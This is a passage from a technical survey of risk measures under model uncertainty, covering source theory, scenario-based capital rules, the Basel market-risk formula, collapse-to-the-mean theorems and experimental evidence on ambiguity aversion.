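The bank can also have a different degree of doubt for each source. In the multiplier criterion this means a separate λ for each, which generalises Strzalecki's version with one trusted and one doubted source. A position that depends on more than one source is harder to value. For independent sources, Shen and colleagues suggest averaging the position over everything outside one source, taking the entropic value with that source's λ, and choosing the highest result over all sources. Because this rule allows for doubt about only one source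 at a time, two independent positions like B, each with λ = 50, have a combined value of 6.01 + 2 = 8.01, whereas the ordinary entropic value is 12.02.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Source Theory*, start from psychology rather than capital rules. Their example is a manager who can buy components from a local or a foreign supplier. She thinks the components are equally likely to fail, but prefers the local supplier because she knows it better. Investors who favour domestic over foreign shares may have similar preferences.

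In source theory each source S has its own probability measure P_S, and the person is indifferent between two acts from the same source if they have the same law under P_S. Baillon and colleagues call such a source uniform. She then weights the probabilities with a function w_S that belongs to the source:

W(E) = w_S(P_S(E)), for every event E in S

W(E) is a capacity, as in Choquet expected utility, but it is far more tractable than a general capacity because it needs only one probability measure and one function for each source. Baillon and colleagues compare two sources by calculating which probability in one is worth as much to the person as a given probability in the other.

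We can apply the idea to losses by giving A's and B's sources the same probability of 2% but different distortion functions. The function is 40p for A's source and 50p for B's, each capped at 1. The capital is then 80 for A and 100 for B, the same as in the table above for β = 0.2. A probability p in B's source counts as much as 1.25p in A's.

The two approaches differ in how they treat positions outside the trusted source. Shen and colleagues use one measure P throughout. For doubtful positions they require only general properties such as monotonicity and subadditivity, so two doubtful positions with the same law can have different values. Source theory requires equal treatment within each source, including the doubtful ones. Baillon and colleagues prove that a source is uniform exactly when the person neither likes some of its events more than others nor finds some of their likelihoods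 harder to judge. Ellsberg's urn with three colours is not uniform, because the chance of red is known but the chance of black is not. A share price could also fail to be uniform if there are enough data for ordinary days but not for crashes.

Shen and colleagues add that monotonicity is hard to build into source theory when two positions depend on different sources. Baillon and colleagues assume monotonicity for all acts. Neither theory is of much use to a bank that cannot sort its events into sources.

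### Scenarios, and when the losses happen

Wang and Ziegel (2018), in *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation*, replace the trusted source with a list of scenarios, each a probability measure on all events. A measure is based on the list if

X and Y have the same law under every scenario in the list ⟹ ρ(X) = ρ(Y)

With a single scenario this is ordinary law invariance. If the list contains every probability measure, it is no restriction, because two positions with the same law under every measure are the same position. If the bank lists the candidate models for B, it may treat A and B differently, but it must charge B the same as any other loss of 100 that has the same probability as B under each model.

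Wang and Ziegel raise an objection to law-based measures that would apply even if P were perfectly accurate. A loss's distribution does not show whether the loss falls in a financial crisis or in ordinary times, which matters to supervisors. Wang and Ziegel give the example of a lottery and an insurance contract, whose payoffs may have the same distribution but mean very different things to the holder.

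Suppose that crises have a probability of 10% and A's event happens only in a crisis. Position H also loses 100 with probability 2% and has an equally long record, but it never loses money in a crisis. The two scenarios are P given a crisis and P given no crisis:

| | A | H |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the loss under P | 2% | 2% |
| Probability given a crisis | 20% | 0% |
| Probability given no crisis | 0% | 2.2% |
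| ES under P | 80 | 80 |
| ES given a crisis | 100 | 0 |
| ES given no crisis | 0 | 88.9 |
| Highest ES over the two scenarios | 100 | 88.9 |
| Average ES, with 90% of the weight on the crisis | 90 | 8.9 |

Partial law invariance does not help here because the bank trusts both probabilities, so it still has to charge A and H the same. Applying the measure to the total loss, as in the earlier defence of law invariance, resolves the complaint for a single bank, but a supervisor oversees many banks. Two banks' total losses can have the same law even if one bank is in danger during crises and the other only in good times, and the failure of the first is worse for everyone else.

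Fund ratings raise the same issue. *Rating Criteria, Risk Measures, and Risk Consistency* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Morningstar scores a fund by the average of (1 − L)⁻² − 1, where L is the share of the investment that the fund loses. If booms and recessions are equally likely, a fund that gains 10% in a boom and loses 10% in a recession scores about 0.03. A fund that does the reverse gets the same score, although most investors would prefer it. Guo and colleagues propose scores that depend on the state of the economy. Credit rating agencies already calculate default probabilities or expected losses under several scenarios.

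Wang and Ziegel's property implies partial law invariance for certain sources. Shen and colleagues take the ratio of each state's likelihood under each scenario to its likelihood under P. They show that a measure based on the list is G-law-invariant for every source G that is independent of these ratios. In the crisis example, this covers any source that is independent of whether a crisis happens, which rules out the events of A and H. For B, it covers events that are independent of everything on which the candidate models differ.

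#### Ways to combine the scenarios

The highest ES over all scenarios, which Wang and Ziegel call Max-ES, is coherent, but it can be lower than the ES under P. Their example has eight equally likely states, and the two scenarios are the first four states and the last four. A position loses 1 in each of the first four states, 2 in the eighth and nothing in the others, so each scenario contains only part of the loss. ES over the worst half of cases is 1 under both scenarios. Under P, the worst half consists of the loss of 2 and three losses of 1, so ES is 1.25.

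One remedy is to take the highest VaR over the scenarios at each level and then average over the levels. This gives 1.5 in the example. For scenarios of this kind, it is never below the ES under P, but it is not always coherent. Another remedy is to draw an independent loss from each scenario and calculate the ES of the largest of these losses. This also gives 1.5, and it is always coherent.

Wang and Ziegel also prove a counterpart of Kusuoka's theorem for scenarios that exclude each other, such as "crisis" and "no crisis". Every coherent measure based on such a list has the form

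ρ(X) = sup over w in 𝒲 of Σ wᵢ ∫ ES_s(X under Qᵢ) hᵢ(ds), summed over the scenarios Qᵢ

Here w is a set of weights on the scenarios, and for each w the distributions hᵢ weight the levels of ES. The formula therefore uses only ES, weighted averages and maxima. The theorem does not cover two models that give B's event probabilities of 1% and 5%, since both consider the event possible.

### When the list of models can change

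A fixed list leaves open what should happen to the capital when the bank revises its models. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, therefore define a generalised risk measure Ψ(X | 𝒬), which has two inputs, a position X and a set of models 𝒬. When the set contains a single model, law invariance can take three forms:

- Loss law invariance: if X and Y have the same law under P, then Ψ(X | P) = Ψ(Y | P).
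- Scenario law invariance: if X has the same law under P and Q, then Ψ(X | P) = Ψ(X | Q).
- Strong law invariance: if the law of X under P is the law of Y under Q, then Ψ(X | P) = Ψ(Y | Q).

Loss law invariance is ordinary law invariance applied to each model separately. VaR and ES have all three properties. Fadina and colleagues consider loss law invariance desirable in general, but not scenario law invariance. Suppose a position has the same law under a model of a good economy and a model of a severe downturn such as the one caused by COVID-19. A risk manager may still want more capital for it in the downturn. Variational preferences can represent this because the penalty depends on the model.

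Loss and scenario law invariance together imply the strong form. Suppose that X loses 100 with probability 2% under P, and that Y does so under Q. As in Liebrich's uniqueness proof, some event has probability 2% under both models. Let Z lose 100 on that event. Then

Ψ(X | P) = Ψ(Z | P) = Ψ(Z | Q) = Ψ(Y | Q)

where the outer equalities use loss law invariance and the middle one uses scenario law invariance. Fadina and colleagues prove the general result under a mild technical condition on the states.

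Having the model as an input also gives a new argument for ES over VaR. Suppose that one analyst gives B's event a probability of 1% and another gives it 5%, and the manager averages the two models with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Fadina and colleagues require the capital under the averaged model to be at least the weighted average of the analysts' figures, because their disagreement is a further reason for concern. ES meets this requirement, since it is 80 under the averaged model and the weighted average is 55. VaR does not, since it is 0 under the averaged model and the weighted average of the analysts' figures, 0 and 100, is 25.

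They add that when two models agree on the probability of an event, the capital for a loss on that event should be the corresponding average of the two figures. Together with loss law invariance, monotonicity, cash invariance and additivity for comonotonic positions, these conditions imply that the measure is a distortion risk measure with the same concave distortion function for all models. It is therefore coherent and strongly law-invariant, though neither property was assumed.

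### The Basel formula for market risk

As Wang and Ziegel describe it, the capital formula in the Basel Committee's 2016 standard for market risk starts with a law-invariant measure and ends with one that depends on scenarios. The formula uses losses over ten trading days and treats each position as a function of risk factors such as share prices, interest rates and exchange rates. The 2016 and 2019 standards both use expected shortfall (ES) at 97.5%.

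The stress adjustment replaces the current ES with an estimate for a bad year:

1. Calculate the ES at 97.5% with all risk factors, using current data. Suppose that it is 120.
2. Calculate it again with a reduced set of risk factors that have data going back at least to 2007. Suppose that it is 100.
3. Divide the first figure by the second, and use 1 if the ratio is lower than that. The ratio is 1.2 here. The bank must choose the reduced set so that the ratio stays below 4/3.
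4. Calculate the ES of the reduced set for the 12-month period that makes it highest. Suppose that it is 250.
5. Multiply: 250 × 1.2 = 300.

The dependence adjustment then limits the benefit of diversification. The bank repeats the calculation separately for each of five classes of risk (interest rates, shares, exchange rates, commodities and credit spreads) and adds the results. Suppose that the sum is 500. The formula gives half the weight to each figure:

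0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 500 = 400

Finally, the bank compares this figure with 1.5 times its average over the last 60 days and holds the larger amount.

If all risk factors have long records, the stress adjustment is Max-ES, with each 12-month period as a scenario. The sum over the five classes equals the ES in a scenario where all classes have their worst outcomes together. The whole formula therefore combines ES figures by maxima and weighted averages, as in Wang and Ziegel's theorem.

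It treats some positions with equal laws differently. Suppose A's event concerns interest rates, B's concerns shares, and the two are independent. Without the stress adjustment, the ES of A + B is 101.6 and the separate figures sum to 160, so the dependence adjustment gives 130.8. A portfolio of shares alone with the same law as A + B needs 101.6. The difference of 29.2 is a charge for relying on a model of how shares and interest rates move together.

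The formula is cautious about dependence, but its adjustment for factors with short records is much cruder. In the example, these factors add 20% to the ES in current conditions, and the formula assumes that they would also add 20% in the worst year. If B's event is rare in calm times and common in crises, its share of the stressed figure is far too small.

Wang and Ziegel tested the stress adjustment on two portfolios, one of Apple and Walmart shares and one of BMW and Siemens shares. For each day they compared the ES from the past 250 days with the highest ES over all periods of that length in the past ten years. Ordinary ES ranged from 2% to 9% of the portfolio's value, while stress-adjusted ES stayed between 6% and 9%. Ordinary ES was low just before the 2007 crisis and then rose sharply, so a bank using it would have entered the crisis with too little capital and needed to raise more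 in the middle of it.

In the test, the result also depends heavily on the choice of period. The figure for the American portfolio stayed high until 1998, then fell because the crash of October 1987 had dropped out of the ten-year window, although the shares were no safer.

### Who chooses the source and the scenarios?

Fadina and colleagues describe a simplified division of labour in which the regulator specifies the risk measure and the rules for choosing scenarios. Inside the bank, a risk analyst models the scenarios and calculates the capital, a portfolio manager picks positions, and a model risk manager backtests the models.

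The bank gains from a short list of models because, under any worst-case rule, removing a model never raises the capital. If the models for B give its event probabilities of 1%, 2% and 5%, the capital is 100, and without the 5% model it falls to 80. Backtests, which are meant to prevent this, work badly for the positions where the choice of models matters most. B's short record is compatible with a probability of 5%, but it gives little reason to restore that model.

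A regulator who fixes the list removes this temptation, but the portfolio manager then knows which scenarios count and can look for positions that earn a high return because they lose money in a scenario not on the list. If the list contains only years since 2007, a position that fails under conditions like those of 1987 may need hardly any capital. The clearing house of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange sets margin requirements from the largest loss over a list of hypothetical market moves, and any such list can be exploited in the same way.

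A longer list of scenarios closes some of these gaps but makes each scenario harder to estimate. In another test, Wang and Ziegel divided the past 250 days into four scenarios by whether share prices were high or low and whether markets were volatile or calm. Each scenario had about 62 days, so the ES at 90% depended on about six days. An ES at 97.5% would depend on only one or two. Using scenarios also requires the bank to know what happened on each day as well as how much it lost, which law invariance was supposed to make unnecessary.

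Choosing a trusted source carries a different risk, because the bank can include too much or too little. If it includes B's event, it holds equal capital for A and B, as under full law invariance, and formally declares that the event's probability is beyond doubt. If it leaves out events that it understands well, it holds more capital than it needs and passes up good investments. The number of records is a reasonable guide but not a sufficient one. Banks had plenty of data on American mortgage losses from 1995 to 2002, and in 2006 those losses could easily have passed for a trusted source.

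## When equal treatment and caution about the model exclude each other

Expected Shortfall, the entropic value and the worst case over a ball around P all treat A and B alike, so none makes the bank more careful about B. The worst case over the candidate models does, but it does not preserve equal treatment. It would be convenient to have one rule that assigns each event a single probability, so that equal laws need equal capital, and also includes a safety margin in case those probabilities are wrong.

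Some rules combine equal treatment with caution about the model, but they have to be cautious about every event, including coin tosses and events with very long records. If the bank fully trusts even one probability, equal treatment rules out caution about the others.

### Agreement on one event

Marinacci (2002), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors*, proved this for maxmin expected utility when all measures in a person's prior set give some event the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1. Such a person can be probabilistically sophisticated only if she maximises expected utility, with a single measure in her prior set.

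The candidate models for A and B meet the condition because they all give A's event a probability of 2%. A bank that takes the worst expected loss over these models therefore cannot be probabilistically sophisticated. It violates law invariance under every reference model, not only under P.

Strzalecki gives an elementary proof. Suppose that the person is probabilistically sophisticated with some measure q, which need not be P. Her prior set is then law-invariant under q, so it contains every rearrangement of each of its measures. Agreement on A's event then spreads in three steps:

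1. Events of the same size. Let E be an event to which q gives the same probability as A's event, and suppose that some prior gives E 3%. Exchange this prior's densities on E and on A's event. The result is also in the prior set, and it gives A's event 3%. But all priors give A's event 2%, so they must all give E 2% too. (If the two events overlap, one exchanges only the parts that they don't share.)
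2. Smaller events. Let F and F′ be disjoint events that are equally likely under q but less likely than A's event. Add the same third event to both, chosen so that each total is as likely under q as A's event. By step 1, every prior gives the two totals the same probability, so it also gives F and F′ the same probability.
3. All other events. Divide the states into 1,000 events that are equally likely under q. By step 2, every prior gives each of them 1/1,000. If q gives B's event 3%, one can choose the division so that B's event consists of exactly 30 of the pieces, and every prior gives it 3%.

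With finer divisions, the same argument covers every event, so each prior equals q. The person may assign any single probability to B's event, but she cannot keep the range from 1% to 5%.

### What agreement means for behaviour

Nobody can observe a maxmin decision maker's priors directly, but Strzalecki shows that they agree on an event exactly when her bets on that event satisfy the independence axiom. For example, a bank that ranks positions by their worst expected loss over the candidate models is indifferent between A and a sure loss of 2. It remains indifferent when each is mixed equally with A′, the position that loses 100 unless A's event happens. Half of A and half of A′ make a sure loss of 50, and half of the sure loss of 2 and half of A′ have a worst expected loss of 1 + 49 = 50.

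B also fails the same test. The bank is indifferent between B and a sure loss of 5. Half of B plus half of B′ again gives a sure loss of 50, but half of the sure loss plus half of B′ is equivalent to a sure loss of 2.5 + 49.5 = 52.

Strzalecki concludes that a maxmin decision maker cannot use expected utility for some events and another probability-based attitude to risk for the rest. If a maxmin decision maker is probabilistically sophisticated and satisfies independence for bets on one coin, they satisfy it for all bets.

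His main result extends the theorem to variational preferences, where each model has a cost. It assumes that, for each cost level, the models with exactly that cost agree on an intermediate probability for some event. The event can differ across levels, so this is weaker than requiring all models of finite cost to agree on one event. Under this assumption, variational preferences that are probabilistically sophisticated reduce to expected utility.

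The proof uses a theorem of Maccheroni and his coauthors that rearranging a model doesn't change its cost for a probabilistically sophisticated person. The three steps therefore apply to the set of models with any given finite cost, and this set can contain only q. Since q has cost zero, all other models have infinite cost. The argument doesn't apply to multiplier preferences because only impossible and certain events have the same probability under all models with a given positive relative entropy.

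### Rules that are cautious about everything

The two-parameter family of Grant and Kajii consists of rules that are both maxmin and probabilistically sophisticated without being expected utility. For losses and linear utility,

ρ(X) = ε × (largest possible loss) + (1 − ε) × ES_γ(X)

where ES_γ is the average loss over the worst 1 − γ of cases. With ε = 0 and γ = 97.5% this is the usual ES, and with both parameters at zero it is the expected loss. With γ = 0 and a positive ε it is the kind of mixture that explained the Allais choices earlier.

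Take ε = γ = 10%. The largest loss of A is 100, and its average loss over the worst 90% of cases is 2/0.9, so

ρ(A) = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2/0.9 = 12

and B has the same value. As in the case γ = 0, each prior puts 10% of its weight on an almost arbitrary model. The other 90% is now on P conditional on some event of probability at least 90%, or on an average of such conditional models, instead of on P itself. These priors give the following ranges:

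| Event | Probability under P | Lowest prior | Highest prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's event | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| B's event | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| Heads on a fair coin | 50% | 40% | 60% |

The bank acts as if a coin it knows to be fair could land heads 40% or 60% of the time. No event has the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, under every prior, so Marinacci's theorem does not apply.

All other rules that are both maxmin and probabilistically sophisticated can be built from these. A distortion risk measure gives a loss event of probability p the weight g(p). For Grant and Kajii's rules, g(0) = 0, and for p > 0, g(p) is a straight line that starts at ε, reaches 1 at p = 1 − γ, and stays there. Any concave g is the pointwise minimum of a collection of such functions, so its prior set is the intersection of their prior sets. Grant and Kajii prove that every probabilistically sophisticated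 maxmin rule takes the worst case over a set of concave distortions.

Their characterisation also gives a short proof of Marinacci's theorem for maxmin. If all priors agree that an event has probability p, the weights of the event and its complement add up to 1, so g(p) + g(1 − p) = 1. A concave g with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1 never lies below the diagonal, so the two weights can add up to 1 only if g touches the diagonal at both p and 1 − p. A concave curve that does so is the diagonal itself. With ε = γ = 10%, the weights of A's event and its complement are 0.12 and 1, which add up to 1.12 instead of 1.

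### Is one agreed event a mild assumption?

Marinacci considers the condition mild because it requires only that one event be unambiguous. Grant and Kajii reply that it isn't "so innocuous", because it excludes their whole family, including the mixtures of P with arbitrary models that economists already use in applications. They concede that Marinacci's argument is convincing if the prior set describes only how the person perceives ambiguity. But theorists disagree about how to separate that perception from her tastes. Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition of ambiguity aversion separates the two completely, while Epstein's definition does not have to.

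A bank makes only a mild assumption if it supposes that its candidate models agree on the probability of some event, because they can all include a fair coin or a random number generator. The same assumption is strong for the prior set of a risk measure. The prior set of ES at 97.5%, for example, contains models that give heads on a fair coin any probability from 0 to 100%, because the set reflects a dislike of large losses rather than what the bank knows.

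A bank that uses the worst-case ES over its candidate models might therefore hope to escape the problem, since its prior set has no agreed event. But a simple argument shows that it cannot be law-invariant under P while it trusts A's event and doubts B's. Suppose that it were. Every loss of 100 with probability 2% under P would need the same capital as A, which is 80, so no candidate model could give such an event more than 2%. Now divide the states into fifty events, each with probability 2% under P. Their probabilities add up to 100% under every candidate, so no candidate could give any of them less than 2% either. All candidates would then have to give B's event 2%, because one can choose it as one of the fifty. (The rule could still be law-invariant under some other model that gives A's event less than 2%, but a bank that has 10,000 records of that event would hardly choose such a model.)

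So the conflict arises for ES under P even under the weaker and more natural assumption that the candidates agree on one event. Unlike in Marinacci's result, the bank remains averse to risk. It may keep ES, but only with a single model.

### Prices without a spread

Researchers in insurance and finance came across the same conflict when they studied prices. Suppose that a dealer uses ρ to set prices. She charges ρ(A) to insure a customer against A's event. If she buys the same insurance herself, she holds the position −A, which gains 100 if the event happens, and she will pay at most −ρ(−A). The difference between the two prices is the bid-ask spread,

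ρ(A) + ρ(−A)

| Rule | Sells insurance at | Buys insurance at | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss under P | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Entropic value, λ = 50 | 6.01 | 0.87 | 5.14 |
| ES at 97.5% | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Under ES, the dealer buys at zero because −A never loses money and none of its worst 2.5% of cases brings a gain. For a worst-case expected loss, the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest expected loss over the prior set, which is 0 for A and 4 for B under the candidate models. An agreed event is thus one that the dealer can trade without a spread.

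Actuaries in the 1990s proposed pricing insurance with law-invariant Choquet integrals, and one of them, Shaun Wang, later tried to use such rules for financial derivatives too. The difficulty, as Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci showed in 2004, is that such a price must be the expected value under P if splitting a position brings no benefit and even one risky payoff has no bid-ask spread. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin extended the result to convex risk measures in 2005. In *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean* (2021), Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues removed the restriction to bounded positions and most of the other assumptions.

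For a coherent measure one can see the reason from A alone. Suppose that ρ(−A) = −ρ(A). By subadditivity, adding A to any position X raises the value by at most ρ(A), and removing A again lowers it by at least as much as it rose. So

ρ(X + A) = ρ(X) + ρ(A)

By law invariance, the same holds for every other loss of 100 with probability 2%. Fifty such losses on disjoint events add up to a sure loss of 100. If each has price r, then 50r = 100 and r = 2, which is the mean. The price differences between smaller events vanish as in Strzalecki's second step, so the price of every position with finitely many outcomes is its mean. Continuity extends this to the remaining positions. Bellini and colleagues use the same idea in general, since sums and multiples of positions with the law of A come arbitrarily close to every other position.

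#### Market prices

In an actual market, the price of insurance against A's event rarely equals its mean payout. Suppose everyone can buy and sell this insurance at 3. A law-invariant rule that reproduces this price must also assign 3 to each of fifty similar contracts on disjoint events. Together they pay 100 for certain and cost 150, so the rule violates cash invariance. Bellini and colleagues show that even without cash invariance, the rule must be a multiple of the mean, in this case 1.5 times the mean. It would then price a contract that pays 100 on heads at 75, and a certain 100 at 150.

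In standard finance theory, market prices without frictions are expected values under a risk-neutral measure, which differs from P unless all assets have the same expected return. The prices are law-invariant under that measure and not under P. Bellini and colleagues note that recent work on pricing insurance consistently with markets requires law invariance only for some payoffs, such as those that depend purely on insurance risk. This is a form of partial law invariance.

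Capital rules have the same problem if the bank may hold its capital in a risky asset. Suppose a supervisor measures capital by the amount the bank must invest in a particular share, and each additional share lowers the requirement by the share's price. The share is then a risky payoff without a spread. Bellini and colleagues prove that if such a rule is convex, continuous and law-invariant, it is a multiple of the expected loss plus a constant. If the asset is cash, ES is a valid choice because cash carries no risk.

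They also show that under any continuous, coherent and law-invariant measure other than the mean, if a nonzero position needs no capital, the reverse position needs some. For example, ES is 0 for −A and 80 for A.

### Beyond convex rules

VaR at 97.5% is law-invariant and values both A and −A at 0, whatever the size of the position. It therefore has no spread for A, yet it is not the mean. The collapse to the mean does not apply because VaR is not convex, which raises the question of how far convexity can be relaxed.

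Liebrich replaces convexity with the convex order. Position Y is riskier than X in this order if they have the same mean and Y's ES is at least as high as X's at every level. His theorem covers all continuous rules that never give the riskier position a lower value. VaR violates this requirement because it values a sure loss of 2 at 2 but the riskier position A at 0.

The proof works because a large enough gamble is riskier than almost any position with the same mean. A rule that is indifferent to fair coin tosses at every stake gives a sure loss of 2 the same value as a toss that loses 100 on heads and gains 96 on tails, since the toss also has a mean loss of 2. The ES of the toss is at least that of A at every level. A is therefore riskier than the sure loss but less risky than the toss, so its value lies between theirs. Those two values are equal, so A has the same value as the sure loss,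 as do B and every other position with a mean loss of 2.

The phrase "at every stake" is essential. Consider the measure

ρ(X) = max { E[X], ES(X) − 10 }

which is convex, continuous, cash-invariant and law-invariant. A twentieth of A, which loses 5 with probability 2%, has an ES of 4. Its value is therefore its mean, 0.1, and the reverse position has a value of −0.1, so there is no spread. But the value of A itself is 80 − 10 = 70. A bank can be neutral towards small bets on a coin and still be averse to large ones without any conflict. For a positively homogeneous measure this is impossible, so a coherent measure collapses if it has no spread at any one size.

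Liebrich also connects the collapse to a recent result on insurance by Maccheroni, Marinacci, Wang and Wu, which shows that someone who is always indifferent between full insurance and another contract with the same law must be risk-neutral. Suppose the holder of A can buy a contract that pays 100 whenever A's event happens, or one that pays 100 on a different event of probability 2%. The two payments have the same law, but only the first removes the risk. If the two events never coincide, the holder needs no capital under ES with the first contract and still needs 80 with the second. Law invariance is therefore a sensible requirement for a bank's total position, but not for each hedge on its own.

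#### Back to ambiguity

Liebrich and Munari (2022), in *Law-Invariant Functionals that Collapse to the Mean*, bring the pricing results back to decision theory. They study alpha-maxmin, with weight α on the worst case, and a Choquet integral whose capacity mixes the highest and lowest probabilities of each event in the same way. Neither rule is convex in general. Yet here too, if the rule is law-invariant and the weights of even one event of intermediate probability and its complement add up to 1, the rule is the expected value under P. Marinacci's original theorem also covers alpha-maxmin, under somewhat different assumptions.

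All these results exclude α = 1/2. With this weight and the prior set of ES, A has a value of 40, because its highest expected loss over the set is 80 and its lowest is 0. For A′, the highest is 100 and the lowest is 20, which gives 60. The two values add up to 100, as they would if the priors agreed on the probability of A. Equal weights on the best and worst cases produce this sum for every pair of complementary bets, so the test cannot detect whether the priors agree. The rule remains law-invariant, but it is far from the mean.

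### The conditions on P and on continuity

The collapse requires an atomless model. Suppose there are only three states, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Every rule is then law-invariant, as in the earlier two-state model. A person can be certain of the first state's probability, let the second's vary between 1/7 and 4/7, and take the worst case. Her priors agree on one event, and she treats equal laws alike, but she does not have a single prior. In a model with a continuous random number, rearrangement would turn her doubt about the second state's probability into doubt about the first's.

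Some form of continuity is also necessary. Bellini and colleagues give the example of a rule that charges nothing for positions with a discrete distribution and an infinite amount for all others. This rule is convex, law-invariant and prices every simple bet without a spread, but it is not the mean. Their theorem excludes it with a continuity condition like the Fatou property. Law-invariant convex risk measures on bounded positions have that property automatically, so the results for ES and similar measures need no extra assumption. Marinacci's theorem for maxmin does not need countable additivity, but Strzalecki's extension to variational preferences needs countably additive models and unbounded utility.

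Cash invariance matters if the position without a spread has a mean of zero. For example, the square of the expected loss is convex, continuous and law-invariant, and it is zero for every fair bet. It depends only on the mean but is not a multiple of it. Bellini and colleagues show that, in this zero-mean case, every convex, continuous and law-invariant functional depends only on the mean, and that adding cash invariance restores the full collapse.

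For unbounded positions, the right notion of continuity is less obvious. In *Do Law-Invariant Linear Functionals Collapse to the Mean?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2021) study rules that are linear for all positions and change little when the change in a position is small in norm. On nearly all commonly used spaces of positions, every law-invariant rule of this kind is a multiple of the mean. But they also construct a space on which some law-invariant rules of this kind are not multiples of the mean. The exceptions come from the extreme tails of unbounded positions, since even these rules equal a multiple of the mean on bounded positions, including A and B.

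## Is it reasonable to treat equal probabilities differently? Experiments and arguments

A bank that fully trusts the probability of one event cannot be cautious about the probabilities of other events and still treat equal probabilities alike. To choose between caution and equal treatment, it needs to know whether treating equal probabilities differently is a sensible response to poor evidence or a mistake. Some experiments help to answer this because they also test how well the same people reason about known probabilities.

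### Urns whose contents come from a lottery

In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) tested whether people who avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn also fail to combine known probabilities. Subjects bet on the colour of a ball from each of four urns, each holding ten balls that were red or black, and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The computer made a random offer and bought the bet if the offer was above the stated price, so subjects had a reason to state their prices honestly. One group of 104 people played for 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and a second group of 38 played for 20 dollars.

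| Urn | Contents | Mean price, $2 prize | Mean price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 red, 5 black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| 3 | Number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10 | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| 4 | All red or all black, with equal chances | 0.95 | 7.74 |

Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give a 50% chance of winning. Subjects who multiply the probabilities of the two stages should therefore price them equally. Only 23 of the 142 subjects priced them equally, and 22 of these also gave urns 1 and 2 the same price. Of the 114 subjects who priced urns 1 and 2 differently, 113 also failed to price urns 1, 3 and 4 equally.

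These counts exaggerate how many people care about ambiguity, because even a small difference in price counts as unequal treatment. Seventeen subjects named exactly half the prize for every urn, perhaps only because it is an obvious number, but the association remained when Halevy excluded them.

The results fit the theories in the earlier sections poorly. In their usual form, Choquet and maxmin expected utility imply equal prices for urns 1, 3 and 4, but Halevy found only one subject who priced those three equally and urn 2 lower. He sorted most of the others into two groups of 58 subjects each. One group priced urns 1 and 4 about equally but urn 3 differently. In the other, prices mostly rose or fell steadily from urn 1 to urn 3 to urn 4.

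If people dislike the unknown urn because they cannot multiply probabilities, their choices are a poor guide for a supervisor. Halevy also discusses a kinder explanation, which he developed with Vincent Feltkamp. Suppose that two balls are drawn from an urn, with the first put back, and each ball of the chosen colour pays one prize:

| | Two prizes | One prize | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
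| Urn 3 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Urn 4 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The average number of prizes is 1 in every row, but the spread is smallest for urn 1, so anyone who dislikes risk should prefer it. People often face the same unknown probability repeatedly, so they may have formed a habit of avoiding unknown probabilities, which they carry over to an experiment with a single draw.

#### Do better calculators still avoid the unknown urn?

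Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, repeated the comparison with 115 students and a prize of €50, and found the same association, but much weaker. Of the 30 students who were neutral towards ambiguity, 17 failed to price the two-stage lotteries correctly. Of the 17 students in the whole sample who priced them correctly, 4 still avoided the unknown urn, and all 4 were advanced engineering students from an elite school. Only 20% of the engineers were neutral towards ambiguity, compared with 37.5% of the other students, so mathematical training did not remove the aversion.

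They also report a later experiment in which Halevy taught subjects to combine the probabilities, and between 20% and 30% still treated the unknown urn differently. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), a study of students and policy makers, similarly reports that most subjects combined objective probabilities correctly when these were simple enough, and that attitudes to ambiguity were more closely related to two-stage uncertainty with a subjective second layer.

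So calculation errors explain some Ellsberg choices but not all. A general pessimism may explain others. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva cite their earlier experiment, in which people who made the Allais choices were also more likely to make Ellsberg's. Because the Allais choices involve only known probabilities, a law-invariant rule can represent the pessimism behind them.

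### Stock prices and temperatures

Urn draws are artificial, whereas capital rules concern events like defaults and price falls. In *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (2010), Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues asked 62 students in France about three natural sources of uncertainty on a single day about three months ahead: the change in the French stock index, the temperature in Paris, and the temperature in a remote country. Half of the students made hypothetical choices. One of the other 31 would have a randomly selected choice paid out, with prizes of up to €1,000.

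The researchers inferred each student's subjective probabilities from her willingness to bet. They found the temperature at which she was equally willing to bet on a warmer or a colder day, split the ranges above and below it in the same way, and so on. They also measured how much a bet on each event was worth to her. If a student treats equal probabilities alike within a source, two events that she considers equally likely should be interchangeable in further bets. The tests rejected this in only one of six cases, the remote temperature with hypothetical choices. With 31 students per group, however, the tests could easily have missed small violations.

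The students with real incentives did treat equal probabilities differently when they came from different sources. For probabilities above 50%, they valued bets with known odds more highly than bets on any of the natural sources. They valued known odds more highly than bets on the remote temperature at every probability. Their median probabilities for Paris were close to the temperature records of the past century, so poor knowledge of the odds cannot explain the lower value of the Paris bets. Source theory assumes this pattern of equal treatment within a source but not between sources.

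A first experiment with 67 students and urns of eight colours gave a similar result. A bet that won on one colour received a median weight of 0.19 for both the known and the unknown urn. A bet that won on seven of the eight colours received 0.94 for the known urn and 0.82 for the unknown one. The penalty for ambiguity therefore depended on the likelihood of winning, which a theory with a single degree of ambiguity aversion would not capture.

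### Population samples, unlikely gains and losses

Students are not typical of the population, and small stakes in a laboratory may not show how people treat their savings. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, therefore ran an Ellsberg experiment in a Dutch household survey. They analysed 666 people who had a chance to win €15. They varied the contents of a known urn until the person was indifferent between betting on it and betting on an unknown one. The known urn's chance of winning at that point is the matching probability.

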